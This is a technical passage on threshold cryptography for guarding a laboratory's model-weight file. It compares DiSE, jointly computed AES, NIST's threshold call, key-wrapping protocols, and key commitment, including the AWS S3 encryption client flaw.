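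In Ebrahimi's repair, the encrypting client signs the whole ciphertext with its private key. Custodians verify the signature before they reply, so they reject a ciphertext with even one altered bit. A message authentication code, the usual symmetric tool for this job, would not work if the custodians had to compute it jointly, because they would check a tag by sending the client partial values of the correct one. An attacker could submit an altered ciphertext with a junk tag, learn the correct tag from the failed check, and resubmit the ciphertext with that tag. Signatures avoid this attack because checking one takes only a public key and reveals nothing new.

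The repaired scheme has two drawbacks for bulk data. The client sends the full ciphertext to every custodian it asks, which means three terabytes of traffic for the weight file. Sending a hash instead would avoid this but change the scheme that Ebrahimi proved secure. The scheme also builds on the 1999 design and has no commitment to the message, so a corrupt client can still turn one approval into several valid ciphertexts by signing different masked keys. Adding the client's signature to DiSE or DiAE should give both protections, but that combination needs its own proof.

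### Which of DiSE's claims hold up

DiSE's core construction has lasted better than its first definitions and implementations. Le Mouël and colleagues report that the version with exponents and proofs can be proved secure under a modified form of the definition in *ParaDiSE*. Mukherjee kept the construction and replaced only the DPRF to protect against attackers who choose their targets during the attack.

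No machine assembles a long-term key during encryption or decryption, but in the original design a dealer creates the custodians' secrets and could keep a copy. Le Mouël and colleagues remove the dealer from the exponent version. Each custodian picks a random number and splits it among all of them by Shamir's method, then adds up the shares it has received. These totals are shares of the sum of the random numbers, which nobody knows. All five custodians must be online for this, and if one misbehaves, the protocol does not identify which. Setup takes moderately longer, while encryption and decryption take the same time as before.

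Encryption needs consent in the sense that honest replies limit the number of valid ciphertexts, and nobody can make another without enough of them. An organisation that wants separate permissions for reading and writing should add the threshold signature.

Anyone who adopts DiSE will have to write or commission the software. Agrawal and colleagues published proof-of-concept code, which they warn is not production grade and last updated in May 2020.

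## Computing AES jointly on a shared key

Only software written for DiSE can open a file that DiSE encrypted. Custodians who want to keep a key in shares without adopting a new file format can instead run AES using secure multi-party computation (MPC). They hold shares of an ordinary AES key and exchange messages to produce the same ciphertext that one machine with the whole key would produce.

The main advantage of computing AES jointly is compatibility. As with a split key, the laboratory can start from an existing archive and return to standard software if it later abandons the joint protocol. Researchers have also designed ciphers that are easier than AES to compute jointly. Morita, Pohle and colleagues (2025), in *MAESTRO*, object that cryptanalysts have studied these ciphers far less and that systems that accept only standard ciphers can't use them. Some have other drawbacks. For example,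 MiMC needs about eight times as many rounds as AES for the same level of security.

Joint AES also needs no dealer, because the custodians can generate a random key directly in shares. It avoids the quantum weakness of the exponent-based DPRF as well. *Symphony* (Morita, Pohle and colleagues, 2026), the plan that four of Maestro's designers submitted to NIST, describes its protocols as plausibly secure against quantum computers. The exception is the encrypted connections between the custodians, which an operator can upgrade separately.

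### Three shares of every byte

Maestro is a family of protocols for three custodians, of whom one may be malicious. It uses replicated secret sharing. To share a byte x, the custodians write it as x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃, where each share on its own is random, and each custodian keeps two of the three:

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | x₁, x₂ | x₂, x₃ | x₃, x₁ |

Each custodian lacks one of the three shares, and since that share could have any value, so could x. Any two custodians together hold all three shares. The DPRF built from AES keys uses the same pattern to distribute its keys among custodians.

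Most of AES requires no communication in this form. Shifting the rows moves bytes, mixing the columns multiplies bytes by fixed constants and XORs them, and adding a round key is an XOR. These steps all preserve XOR, so each custodian applies them to its own shares and gets shares of the right answer.

Multiplying two shared values is harder. The product (x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃)(y₁ ⊕ y₂ ⊕ y₃) has nine terms, and for each term some custodian holds both of the shares needed. Custodian 1 can compute x₂y₂, x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, custodian 2 can compute x₃y₃, x₂y₃ and x₃y₂, and custodian 3 can compute the rest. Each custodian then has one share of the product but needs two, so it masks its share with a random value, chosen so that the three masks cancel, and sends the masked share to one neighbour. Every multiplication therefore requires each custodian to send one short message, and the next step cannot start until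 the message arrives.

The AES substitution table, or S-box, needs such multiplications because it replaces each byte with its multiplicative inverse in GF(2⁸) before applying a fixed linear map and a constant. Morita and colleagues make the inversion more efficient with a technique from hardware design. They rewrite the byte as two 4-bit halves, so the inversion takes three multiplications of 4-bit values and the inverse of one 4-bit value v. That inverse equals v¹⁴, or v²·v⁴·v⁸. Each party can square its share locally because (a ⊕ b)² = a² ⊕ b² in these fields, so the inverse adds only two multiplications.

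Each S-box thus takes five 4-bit multiplications, for which each custodian sends 20 bits over three rounds of messages. AES-128 applies the S-box 16 times in each of its ten rounds, so each custodian sends 3,200 bits per block over 30 rounds of messages.

### Looking up a secret entry in a public table

Maestro can also replace the 4-bit inversion, or the whole S-box, with a table lookup. The table is public, but the custodians must not learn which entry they are reading. They prepare a random number r and a one-hot vector, which is a list of bits with a single 1 in position r. Both stay in shares, so none of the custodians knows r.

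The first four entries of the S-box, numbered 0 to 3, are 63, 7C, 77 and 7B in hexadecimal. For a table of just these entries, if the secret index is v = 2 and the random number is r = 3, the one-hot vector is (0, 0, 0, 1).

1. The custodians open c = v ⊕ r = 2 ⊕ 3 = 1. This tells them nothing about v, because r is random and they never use it again.
2. They rearrange the table so that position j holds entry c ⊕ j. The new order is 7C, 63, 7B, 77.
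3. For each share of the one-hot vector, they XOR together the entries at the positions where that share has a 1.

| | Bits | Entries selected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 7C ⊕ 7B | 07 |
| Share 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 63 ⊕ 7B ⊕ 77 | 6F |
| Share 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7C ⊕ 63 | 1F |

The results XOR to 77, which is entry 2 of the original table. As before, each custodian holds two of the three shares, so nobody has seen the 77. The only message came in step 1.

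Most of the work is in preparing the one-hot vectors. For a 16-entry table, the custodians generate four secret-shared random bits and multiply them in every combination, which takes 11 one-bit multiplications. Building a 256-entry vector the same way takes 247. Maestro instead combines two 16-entry vectors, which takes 22 bits of traffic. None of this depends on the data, so the custodians can do it in advance.

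In the *Symphony* preview, Morita and colleagues give the cost of three versions. Traffic is per custodian, and the speeds include preparation.

| Method for the S-box | Rounds per block | Bits per block | Blocks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications only | 30 | 3,200 | 42,799 |
| 16-entry lookup | 20, plus 2 in advance | 2,560, plus 1,760 in advance | 40,533 |
| 256-entry lookup | 10, plus 2 in advance | 2,560, plus 3,520 in advance | 22,280 |

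The version without lookups has the highest throughput. Lookups help when the custodians are far apart and want a single result quickly, because they reduce the number of times the custodians must wait for one another.

### Security with abort

A malicious custodian can corrupt a multiplication by sending its neighbour a false value. Maestro checks all the products after the computation runs but before anyone receives the output. The custodians choose random weights after the products are fixed, use them to combine the claimed products into one sum, and repeatedly halve its length until a single multiplication remains to test. They work in a field of 2⁶⁴ elements, where errors almost never cancel by chance. In the versions that Morita and colleagues measured, a false result passes the check with a probability of at most about 2⁻³⁷, or one in 137 billion.

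The check adds almost no traffic but a lot of computation. On the fastest network, the multiplication-only version processed 729,822 blocks a second without protection against a malicious custodian who deviates from the protocol, and 48,924 with it.

Security with abort means that the honest custodians either get the correct output or stop without one. A malicious custodian cannot make them accept a wrong ciphertext, but it can force an abort every time, and the definition does not require the honest custodians to identify it. In the exponent-based DPRF, by contrast, the client can identify a malicious custodian from its failed proof and ask another custodian instead.

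The computation also stops if an honest custodian's server crashes. Any two of the three custodians can reconstruct the key, but all three must be online to use it without reconstructing it. The method extends to larger groups, but using the key this way still takes more custodians than reconstructing it. With five custodians, it can keep the key secret from any two, but all five must take part. A laboratory that also wanted to tolerate two absences would need seven. The implementation so far covers only three.

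### Garbled circuits

Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMPC*, propose a route to joint AES that tolerates more corruption. It builds on garbled circuits, which treat the cipher as a network of logic gates joined by wires. In the basic version with two parties:

1. One party, the garbler, picks two random strings for every wire, one standing for 0 and the other for 1.
2. For each gate, the garbler encrypts the correct output string under each of the four possible pairs of input strings and shuffles the four results.
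3. The other party, the evaluator, receives one string for each input wire. For its own inputs it uses oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of two messages without revealing which.
4. At each gate the evaluator can decrypt only one of the four results. This gives it the string for the next wire, but it does not know whether that string stands for 0 or 1.
5. The garbler reveals the meaning of the strings on the output wires only.

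A dishonest garbler could encode the wrong circuit. MiniMPC uses authenticated garbling, in which the parties produce the encrypted tables together and attach authentication codes to their shares of the bits, so they detect tampering and abort.

The number of message rounds does not grow with the depth of the circuit, which suits custodians on different continents, but the traffic is much heavier. For an older three-party garbled-circuit protocol, Morita and colleagues count 614,400 bits per AES block, 192 times the figure for Maestro's multiplication-only version. At that rate, encrypting the weight file would generate 4.8 petabytes of traffic. Cui and colleagues have not yet published speeds for MiniMPC, which they plan to test with up to 32 parties.

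MiniMPC keeps the key secret as long as one party is honest, which makes it a better fit than Maestro for the laboratory's three-of-five rule. The five custodians could hold Shamir shares of the AES key. Any three would multiply their shares by the Lagrange weights, which turns them into shares that simply XOR to the key, and then run MiniMPC among themselves. The custodians would still have to guard against someone entering a false share, for instance by jointly encrypting a fixed test block and comparing the result with a recorded value. (The test block must not be all zeros, because its encryption is the secret H that protects GCM's tags.)

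### Seventeen days for one terabyte

The one-terabyte weight file has 62.5 billion blocks. In counter mode, the custodians would encrypt only the counter values and never handle the weights. At 42,799 blocks a second, this would take 17 days. Each of the three custodians would send 25 terabytes, for a total of 75 terabytes.

The speed comes from batches of 100,000 blocks of AES-128, with the round keys already computed. Each custodian had its own 16-core server, on a local network running at 9.47 gigabits a second. The 2025 conference paper reports 48,924 blocks a second for the same protocol on the same type of server, which would bring the time down to 15 days. It also includes slower networks, tested on older servers:

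| Setting | Blocks per second | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with the whole key, at 1 GB/s | 62,500,000 | 17 minutes |
| Three custodians, 10 Gbit/s, none malicious | 729,822 | 24 hours |
| Three custodians, 10 Gbit/s | 48,924 | 15 days |
| Three custodians, 1 Gbit/s | 18,829 | 38 days |
| Three custodians, 50 Mbit/s, 100 ms round trip | 6,073 | 119 days |

AES-256 has 14 rounds instead of ten, so the job would take about 24 days instead of 17 and generate 35 terabytes of traffic instead of 25. A faster network would not help much, because sending 25 terabytes over 17 days takes only about 137 megabits a second, and the limit is computation. More servers would help, since the blocks are independent. A hundred groups of three could finish in about four hours, but that would use 300 servers for a job that one server can do alone in 17 minutes.

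In return, the client never gets the data key and can decrypt only the blocks that the custodians help with. This is of little use to a client that needs the complete weights. Joint decryption makes more sense when the decrypted data must itself stay in shares. In *MOZAIK* (2026), a platform for analysing data from connected devices, three servers jointly decrypt AES-128-GCM ciphertexts and run a joint machine-learning computation on the output while it is still in shares, without any server seeing the key or the readings.

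### Half a second for one wrapped key

Alternatively, the client can encrypt the file, and the custodians can use the shared AES key only to wrap the file's 32-byte data key. The time this takes then depends mostly on how many AES calls must run in sequence.

AES Key Wrap, a mode that NIST specifies for this purpose, cuts a 256-bit data key into four 8-byte pieces and adds an 8-byte check value. Each step encrypts the check value together with one piece, and half of the output becomes the check value for the next step. The mode goes over the four pieces six times, making 24 AES calls that must run one after another. On one machine this doesn't matter, because 24 calls take well under a microsecond.

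GCM needs four AES calls for the same job: one to compute H, one to mask the tag and two to encrypt the data key. All four inputs are known at the start, so the custodians can process them together. The tag also needs H² and H³. The custodians can compute H² without communicating, so only H³ requires a joint multiplication.

The resource estimates below assume a 256-bit key-encryption key, the 256-entry lookup, and a 20-millisecond message delay between custodians in different cities.

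| | AES Key Wrap | AES-GCM |
|---|---|---|
| AES calls | 24 in sequence | 4 in parallel |
| Rounds of messages | 336 | 15 |
| Traffic per custodian | 26 kB | 4 kB |
| Waiting time | 6.7 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The check for false products adds at least a dozen rounds to each, bringing GCM to a little over half a second and Key Wrap to about seven seconds. Either time is tolerable for a file that the laboratory opens twice a year, and both operations are fast on a local network.

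One advantage of Key Wrap is that it uses no initialization vector. With GCM, a client allowed to choose the vector could use the same one twice and then forge tags, so the custodians should generate it jointly. When unwrapping, they must also avoid revealing the correct tag for a forged ciphertext. They can XOR the submitted tag with the correct one while both are secret-shared, multiply the difference by a secret-shared random number, and open only the product, which is zero if the tags match and random otherwise.

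For a busy service, throughput matters more than delay. At the speed reported in the *Symphony* preview, three servers could wrap about 7,600 data keys a second with AES-256-GCM in large batches. That is too slow for payment processing but many times faster than DiSE with exponents and proofs. However, the DiSE figure comes from a single laptop.

A laboratory that can choose its own format would do better with the DPRF made of AES keys, which needs only one exchange with the client. Joint AES is worth the extra rounds when, for example, an existing archive, a customer's software or a regulator requires the wrapped key to be standard AES.

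### Replacing a hardware module with servers

Servers that jointly wrap and unwrap keys with standard AES can replace a hardware security module, since applications get the same results from either. Unbound Security, which Coinbase bought in 2021, sold such software. It split each key between separate servers that used it together without reassembling it. *Symphony*, a 2026 NIST workshop talk by Pohle, Morita and colleagues, lists a virtual version of the TPM, the security chip found in many computers, as a similar application for its protocols.

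Security depends on keeping the servers separate rather than on tamper-resistant hardware, so they need different administrators. Each server also has to check approvals itself, because splitting the key among them does not ensure that anyone has approved its use.

### NIST's threshold call

Buyers who need a standard will have to wait. NIST issued its call for threshold schemes to collect specifications, open-source code and measurements for public study. The call may lead to recommendations later, but NIST will not select a winner as it did in the AES competition.

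Class N, one of the call's two classes, covers primitives that NIST already specifies. Its category N3 includes AES, the lightweight cipher Ascon, hash functions and message authentication codes. Brandão and Peralta require the key to be held in shares and want interchangeable results, meaning that a conventional program can use the threshold scheme's output. A file that the custodians encrypt jointly must therefore decrypt normally on one machine with the key. Submissions need a proof of security against malicious parties and at least a technical argument about attackers who choose their targets during the attack.

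Class S admits primitives that NIST does not specify. Its category S3 is for symmetric designs that are easier to share than the standard ones. Brandão and Peralta say such a design should improve efficiency in the threshold setting at least tenfold, either for one evaluation or averaged over many. A tenfold gain would cut the time for the terabyte from 17 days to less than two, which is still far too slow. For a single wrapped key, it would save a few kilobytes. Neither improvement is a good reason for the laboratory to give up AES, which cryptanalysts have studied for more than 25 years.

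The three symmetric entries on NIST's list are:

| Entry | What it computes jointly | Corruption it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Symphony | AES, SHA-2, SHA-3 and authentication codes | 1 of 3 parties |
| MiniMPC | Any Boolean circuit, including AES | All but one party |
| Threshcon | Ascon encryption and hashing | Fewer than a third of the parties |

Threshcon's results match the Ascon standard exactly, according to NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), the programme of its July preview talks. With five custodians, Threshcon would tolerate only one malicious custodian, so it does not meet the laboratory's requirement. MiniMPC is also listed under S3 because its protocols can evaluate any circuit, but its preview does not propose a new cipher.

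None of the three is a scheme like DiSE. A DiSE ciphertext is not an AES ciphertext, so DiSE would not qualify for N3. Its DPRF might fit S3, which has a subcategory for pseudorandom functions. But nobody has entered one, and only teams that gave a preview may submit a full package.

The last preview talks took place on October 13, 2026. The original timetable set October 19 as the deadline for complete packages, but NIST now plans to confirm the dates separately. It expected to publish its first report around 2027. The software is also at an early stage. Symphony builds on Maestro's public code, but its designers do not yet test how it handles a custodian that sends malformed messages or none at all. In another part of the call, a published attack recovered the key from an earlier version of TALUS, a threshold signature scheme, and forced a change to its design.

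## Wrapping data keys under a shared key-encryption key

Joint AES takes 17 days for the weight file but only about half a second for the file's 32-byte data key. The client therefore encrypts the terabyte file on its own machine with ordinary AES-GCM and asks the custodians for help only with the data key. Other threshold methods allow the same division of labour. The custodians do the same amount of work for a terabyte as for a single page, so the laboratory can tolerate slow cryptography, slow networks and custodians who are slow to respond.

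The client can encrypt the data key as a DiSE message, derive the data key from the file's identifier, have the custodians wrap it with joint AES, or split it and have each custodian wrap one piece. With all four methods, the client that opens a file obtains that file's whole data key, and no machine assembles a key that opens other files.

### Encrypting the data key with DiSE

The client encrypts the file under a random data key K and then encrypts K as a DiSE message. It stores about 100 bytes alongside the file: DiSE's commitment α, a 64-byte masked copy of K and the random string, and the client's identity.

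To open the file, a client recovers K with the help of any three custodians. The custodians learn who is asking and see α, which reveals nothing about K. The client sends the same α every time, so the custodians can use their logs to link each opening to the original encryption. Using DiSE this way also avoids its double pass over a long message, because it encrypts only the 32-byte K.

### Deriving the data key from the file's identifier

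With a distributed pseudorandom function F, the client does not need to store a wrapped key at all:

1. It picks a new identifier for this version of the file, such as 16 random bytes.
2. It sends the identifier to three custodians and combines their replies into K = F(identifier).
3. It encrypts the file under K, stores the identifier with the ciphertext, and erases K.

Another client can repeat step 2 years later and get the same key. The custodians learn the identifier but not K.

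Geihs and Montgomery contrast a single shared master key with services in which each server stores a separate share for every key. In those services, the database grows with the number of keys, and so does the work of refreshing the shares or adding a server.

The drawback is that the function determines the data key, so the laboratory cannot bring an already encrypted archive under this scheme without re-encrypting it, and a new master key would change every data key. Jarecki, Krawczyk and Resch (2019), in *Updatable Oblivious Key Management for Storage Systems*, mention a simple workaround in which the client uses the function's output as a key-encryption key and wraps a random data key with it locally. The laboratory must then store 60 bytes beside each file again, but it can choose any data key or keep an existing one.

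### Wrapping the data key with joint AES

Here the custodians hold shares of an ordinary AES key-encryption key.

1. The client splits K into random-looking strings that XOR to K, and distributes them among the custodians.
2. The custodians run AES-GCM jointly on the shared key and the shared input.
3. They reveal only the result, a 60-byte wrapped key, which the client stores beside the file.

To unwrap K, the custodians run the computation in reverse and send their shares of K to the client, which XORs them. No custodian sees K. The custodians must exchange messages with one another, which the other three protocols don't require, but the wrapped key is a standard AES-GCM ciphertext.

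### Splitting the data key and wrapping each piece

The last protocol needs no threshold cryptography beyond Shamir's scheme. Each custodian has its own long-term key, unrelated to the others'.

1. The client splits K into five shares with a threshold of three.
2. It has each custodian encrypt one share under that custodian's own key.
3. It stores the five wrapped shares beside the file and erases K and the plain shares.
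4. To open the file, a client sends three custodians their wrapped shares. Each decrypts its share and returns it, and the client rebuilds K.

The custodians don't communicate with one another, and each does one ordinary decryption. They never release their long-term keys, so opening a file exposes only that file's data key, as in the three more elaborate protocols. A thief who copies the storage and breaks into two custodians gets two shares of every data key, but those shares reveal nothing about the keys.

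The shares travel with the file instead of being handed out on paper, so each custodian has only one key to protect, however many files the laboratory has. A custodian can keep its key in a hardware module or rent one from a cloud provider. The five custodians can each use a different maker, so that one firmware bug does not expose all five keys. With AES keys, the scheme has no known weakness against quantum computers.

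| Protocol | Stored beside the file | Needed to encrypt | What a custodian sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiSE message | About 100 bytes | 3 custodians | The client's identity and a commitment |
| Derived key | The identifier | 3 custodians | The identifier |
| Joint AES-GCM | 60 bytes | 3 custodians, exchanging messages | The wrapped key |
| Split and wrap | 305 bytes | All 5 custodians, or none | Its own share of the data key |

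The 305 bytes are five 33-byte shares, each with a 12-byte initialization vector and a 16-byte tag. If the custodians wrap the shares with symmetric keys, all five must be online when the client encrypts, because no custodian can produce another's wrapped share. If they publish public keys instead, the client can wrap every share offline, but anyone else can do the same, so the laboratory loses DiSE's control over who encrypts.

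A million files would need only 305 megabytes of wrapped shares, but maintaining those shares is the main burden. When a sixth custodian joins, someone has to collect three shares of every data key, compute a sixth share and wrap it. For a million files, that means three million unwrapping requests, and the machine that does the work could rebuild every data key. In the other protocols, the custodians issue new shares of one key without changing the files.

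The laboratory could reduce this work by splitting a single key-encryption key and wrapping all its data keys under it, but a client that opened one file would then reconstruct the key that unwraps every file's data key. A better way to reduce the work is to make each custodian an organisation with a key in its own key service. Each organisation can then replace its staff without changing any files.

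### SOPS and Clevis

Two open-source programs already split and wrap keys this way. SOPS encrypts files of passwords and other secrets, and normally wraps each file's data key under several master keys, any one of which opens the file. SOPS's *Key groups* describes the threshold version, which splits the data key by Shamir's scheme, gives each group of master keys one fragment, and lets any key in a group decrypt that group's fragment.

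The laboratory would define five groups, one per custodian, and set the threshold to three. A custodian could list a spare key in its group. Putting all five keys in one group would let any single custodian open the file. If the laboratory didn't set the threshold, it would default to the number of groups, and losing one custodian would make the file impossible to open. SOPS encrypts the values in structured files, so the laboratory would give it a small file containing the data key rather than the terabyte.

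SOPS collects the fragments on one machine, going through the groups in order and trying the master keys in each. Whoever runs it therefore needs access to keys in three groups. If one administrator's login gives access to three of the key services, that administrator can decrypt the file alone, so the custodians have to enforce their approval inside their own services.

Upkeep is tedious. According to SOPS's *Key management*, an operator changes the list of keys by running a command on each encrypted file. If someone has stolen a master key, the operator should remove it and then generate a new data key, since the thief may already have the old one.

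Clevis, a Linux program that mainly unlocks encrypted disks, applies the same idea to servers on a network. It creates a key, splits it, and encrypts each piece with a "pin", a plug-in for one method of protection. A pin can itself be a threshold policy, so the laboratory could require two of three offices and, within each office, one of two servers. For disks, Clevis adds a new random passphrase and stores an encrypted copy of it in the disk's header, which leaves the disk's data key unchanged.

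A common pin is Tang, a small server with a key pair: a secret exponent S and the public value s = gˢ, with the exponent here being S. The client encrypts without sending the server anything secret:

1. It picks a random exponent C, uses s^C as its key, stores c = g^C and erases C.
2. To recover the key, it picks another random exponent E and sends the server x = c · g^E.
3. The server returns x^S.
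4. The client divides the reply by s^E, which leaves c^S. This equals s^C, the original key.

The random E hides c, so neither the server nor an eavesdropper can tell which client is asking or what key it gets. Latchset's *Tang* describes this as binding data to "network presence", meaning that a disk opens only while its computer is on a particular network. Authentication is optional. Requiring three of five Tang servers therefore stops a thief who takes the disk off the network, but not an intruder who has copied c and can reach the servers from inside. The laboratory would have to put its own approval check in front of each server.

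### Custodians that do not know which file they open

Tang's server helps without learning what it helped with. Jarecki and colleagues propose this property, called obliviousness, for storage systems in general. They object that an ordinary key service sees every data key in the clear and sends it over TLS, the usual encrypted web channel, where a configuration error or an inspection device can expose it. The service can also track each file by its wrapped key.

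Their basic system derives the data key from the file's identifier, using the exponent version of the distributed pseudorandom function. The client first blinds its request:

1. It hashes the identifier to a group element h, picks a random exponent r and sends hʳ.
2. The custodians check that the value belongs to the group, raise it to their shares of the secret k and return the results.
3. The client combines the replies into h^(rk), raises that to the power 1/r to get hᵏ, and hashes this together with the identifier to get the data key.

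In the earlier toy group, the file's label hashes to 64 and the secret is 11. With r = 5, the client sends 64⁵ = 93 (mod 103). Custodians 1, 2 and 3, whose shares are 2, 3 and 14, return 100, 30 and 79, which combine to 61. Exponents work modulo 17, so 1/5 is 7, and the client computes 61⁷ = 14, the same value it got without blinding.

The custodians saw only the request, 93. A file whose label hashes to 9 would have produced the same request with r = 13, and so would every other file with some value of r. The request therefore reveals nothing about the file, even to a custodian with unlimited computing power and the whole key. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the data key either. The files are still vulnerable to quantum attack, as in any version based on exponentiation.

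A false reply does lasting harm only at encryption, since GCM's tag exposes a wrong key at decryption. Jarecki and colleagues therefore have the client verify replies when it encrypts and usually skip the check when it decrypts. To verify a reply, the client sends a second blinded value, built from the same h and fresh random exponents, and tests whether the two answers agree with the public value gᵏ. The custodians cannot falsify both answers consistently because they do not know the random exponents. If a proxy combines the replies, the client can use the same software with one server or five. With several custodians, the proxy may still need to check individual replies at decryption to identify who sent a bad one.

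In tests, a client needed 0.4 milliseconds of computation to derive a key with verification and 0.2 milliseconds without it. A web server with eight virtual processors answered about 32,000 requests a second over connections that were already open, but only 6,300 when each request needed a new connection. Even a busy storage service could handle its key requests with a modest number of machines.

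The scheme also suits hardware modules. A custodian has to perform only one operation, which is the same as a standard elliptic-curve key agreement, so all three modules that Jarecki and colleagues tried support it. The laboratory could load one Shamir share into each of five modules, so that no module holds the whole key. This removes the main objection to relying on a single module. The laboratory would have to use a NIST curve, since none of the three modules supported Curve25519.

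### The price in auditing

If a custodian cannot tell which file it is helping to open, it cannot refuse requests for a particular file or log which files a client read. It can still authenticate clients, count their requests and cut them off. Jarecki and colleagues prove, for a version of their system that also supports key changes, that an attacker with a client's credentials can open at most one file per request, though the attacker can choose which file.

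Blinding is a poor tradeoff for the laboratory because it leaves the custodians with nothing to look up in a register of commitments. With DiSE, they can use such a register to catch an intruder who disguises a request for the weight file as something harmless.

Jarecki and colleagues want to hide which record is being opened from the key service, but Dey and colleagues regard that information as essential. In the payment companies Dey and colleagues describe, the key service decides which records each team may read and logs what each query opened. The two groups disagree because they have different custodians in mind. A hospital that rents its custodians from an outside company has good reason to hide which patient's file it opens, while a laboratory that appoints custodians to guard one file wants them to know when someone asks for it.

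In one intermediate arrangement, the custodians can hold a separate key for each client or project, so that they know the client or project but not the file. In another, they use a partially oblivious function, which lets them see one part of the input but not the rest. The version that Jarecki and colleagues compare with their own is considerably slower because it needs groups with extra structure.

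### One ciphertext that opens under two keys

Once the data key and the file are separate objects, someone can pair a file with the wrong key. GCM's tag catches accidental mismatches, but an attacker who chooses the keys can build one ciphertext that passes the tag check under two different keys and decrypts to a different file under each.

GCM computes a tag by multiplying the ciphertext blocks by powers of a secret H, adding the results, and then adding a mask S. Both H and S depend on the key, so an attacker who knows two keys can calculate both pairs of values and choose ciphertext blocks that give the same tag under each key. In a toy version modulo 17, let the tag of two blocks be X₁·H² + X₂·H + S. Under key A, H is 2 and S is 5. Under key B, H is 3 and S is 1. If the attacker sets X₁ to 6, the tag is 12 + 2X₂ under key A and 4 + 3X₂ under key B. Setting X₂ to 8 makes both tags 11.

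In real GCM, one 16-byte block is enough to balance the equation. For each remaining block, the attacker can choose the plaintext under one key but gets gibberish under the other. Many file formats let a reader skip sections, so the attacker can alternate between the keys, placing each file's content in sections that are skipped when the other file is read. In *Fast Message Franking*, Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues used this trick, known as "invisible salamanders", against Facebook's system for reporting abusive attachments. The recipient saw an abusive image, while the report showed a harmless one. The same paper introduced encryptment, which DiAE later adopted.

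A dishonest employee who prepares the laboratory's release could do something similar with weights. The safety team and the production servers would download the same ciphertext with the same checksum, but the safety team would open it with one wrapped key and test a sound model, while the servers would open it with another and load a sabotaged one.

With split-and-wrap, the dishonest client can also make the result depend on which custodians respond. In the earlier example, the secret 11 gave the five custodians the shares 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15. Suppose the client gives custodians 4 and 5 the shares 4 and 13 instead. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 still rebuild 11, but custodians 3, 4 and 5 rebuild 5, because their shares lie on the curve 5 + x². If the ciphertext opens under both keys, neither group gets an error.

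In *Blockcipher-Based Key Commitment for Nonce-Derived Schemes*, Kampanakis, Halevi and colleagues (2025) write that key commitment matters for storage with wrapped keys, since an attacker can wrap different data keys for different users of the same ciphertext. All four work at AWS, whose own storage software had this flaw.

### The flaw in Amazon's storage clients

On December 17, 2025, AWS disclosed the problem in *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025), which covers the Java, Go, .NET, C++, PHP and Ruby programs that encrypt files before uploading them to S3, AWS's storage service. These programs use envelope encryption with AES-GCM and normally store the wrapped data key in the S3 object's metadata. S3 does not let anyone change that metadata without replacing the whole object. Customers can instead keep the wrapped key in a separate "instruction file", which can be replaced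 on its own.

Someone with write access to the storage could therefore make an encrypted file decrypt to something else by replacing only its wrapped key. In an example from AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts*, one user decrypts an object and reads "false", while another, with a different instruction file, reads "true".

CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-14763* (2025), the Croatian listing for the Java version, rates the flaw as having no effect on confidentiality and a high effect on integrity, and considers the attack complex. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14763* (2025), the Spanish listing, rates its severity as medium. The medium rating seems fair because the attacker must have prepared the ciphertext to open under both keys. The insider who encrypted the file can do this, but an outsider who finds an honestly encrypted file in storage and does not know its data key cannot.

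Kampanakis and colleagues note that AWS had already added this protection to its general encryption library and its key service in 2020, five years before adding it to its S3 programs.

### Binding the key to its file

The remedy is key commitment, which ensures that a ciphertext opens under only one key. In its usual form:

1. The client derives two values from the data key with a hash-based function: an encryption key and a commitment string.
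2. It encrypts the file with the encryption key and stores the commitment string with the ciphertext.
3. When opening the file, it recomputes the string from the unwrapped data key and stops if the two differ.

To cheat, an attacker would have to find two data keys with the same commitment string, which is a collision in the hash. Kampanakis and colleagues point out that a function with random-looking outputs might still allow such collisions. They build a suitable function from AES alone, which adds three AES calls per message to the more than 65,000 that a 1 MiB piece of the weight file already takes. Since all the pieces share one data key, the laboratory could use a single 32-byte commitment string for the whole terabyte.

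The string has to stay with the ciphertext, because an attacker could swap it along with the wrapped key if both sat in the same replaceable record. AWS therefore puts it in the object's metadata, and the whole change adds 56 bytes per object. Including the wrapped key in GCM's associated data would not help, because an attacker who knows both data keys can still make the two tags match.

AWS released the change in two steps, first an update that can read files with commitments but does not write them, then a major version that does both. This lets customers upgrade every reader before writing any files with commitments. AWS's *S3 Encryption Client Migration (3.x to 4.x)* warns that a client set to accept older files can still read them but does not protect them against a swapped key. Older files must be encrypted again to get that protection.

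The four wrapping protocols need different amounts of extra work to commit to the data key. DiSE's α already commits to it, so the laboratory only has to store α in the file's header. The identifier determines a derived key, so it belongs in the header too. Joint AES and split-and-wrap each need a separate commitment string. In split-and-wrap, the string also exposes inconsistent shares and, when a custodian returns a wrong share, lets the client recognise which group of three gives the right key.

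Commitment protects the reader, but the custodians need to know which file a wrapped key belongs to before they approve its use. AWS's key service lets a client attach a readable label (an "encryption context") and will not unwrap the key unless the client presents the same label. Joint AES-GCM can carry such a label in its associated data. AES Key Wrap cannot carry one, which is a good reason to prefer GCM here. With split-and-wrap, each custodian can attach the label to its own piece and refuse a request that names another file. A client can still write a false label, so at least one custodian should check it when the file is first encrypted.

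## How much data one approval unlocks

The custodians approve the release of keys, so the amount of data under each key determines how much a client can read after one approval. If the laboratory encrypts its terabyte under one data key, one approval lets a client read all of it. With DiSE, the laboratory could encrypt every record separately, and a client would need the custodians' help for each record it reads.

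### One key for a whole data set

Dey and colleagues object to encrypting all of a payment company's transactions under one key, because analysts allowed to read only one minute of them would get the key to everything. The custodians' logs would then record only that the analysts received the key, not what they read.

Amazon's storage service offers a similar choice, though without threshold custodians. Normally the service contacts AWS's key service each time a client reads or writes an object encrypted under a customer's key. Customers can switch to a bucket-level key, which the storage service keeps for a limited time and uses to make data keys for many objects. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, this cuts the cost of key requests by up to 99%. But later reads under the same bucket-level key bypass the access policy on the customer's key and don't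 appear in the key service's log, and the remaining log entries name the bucket instead of the object.

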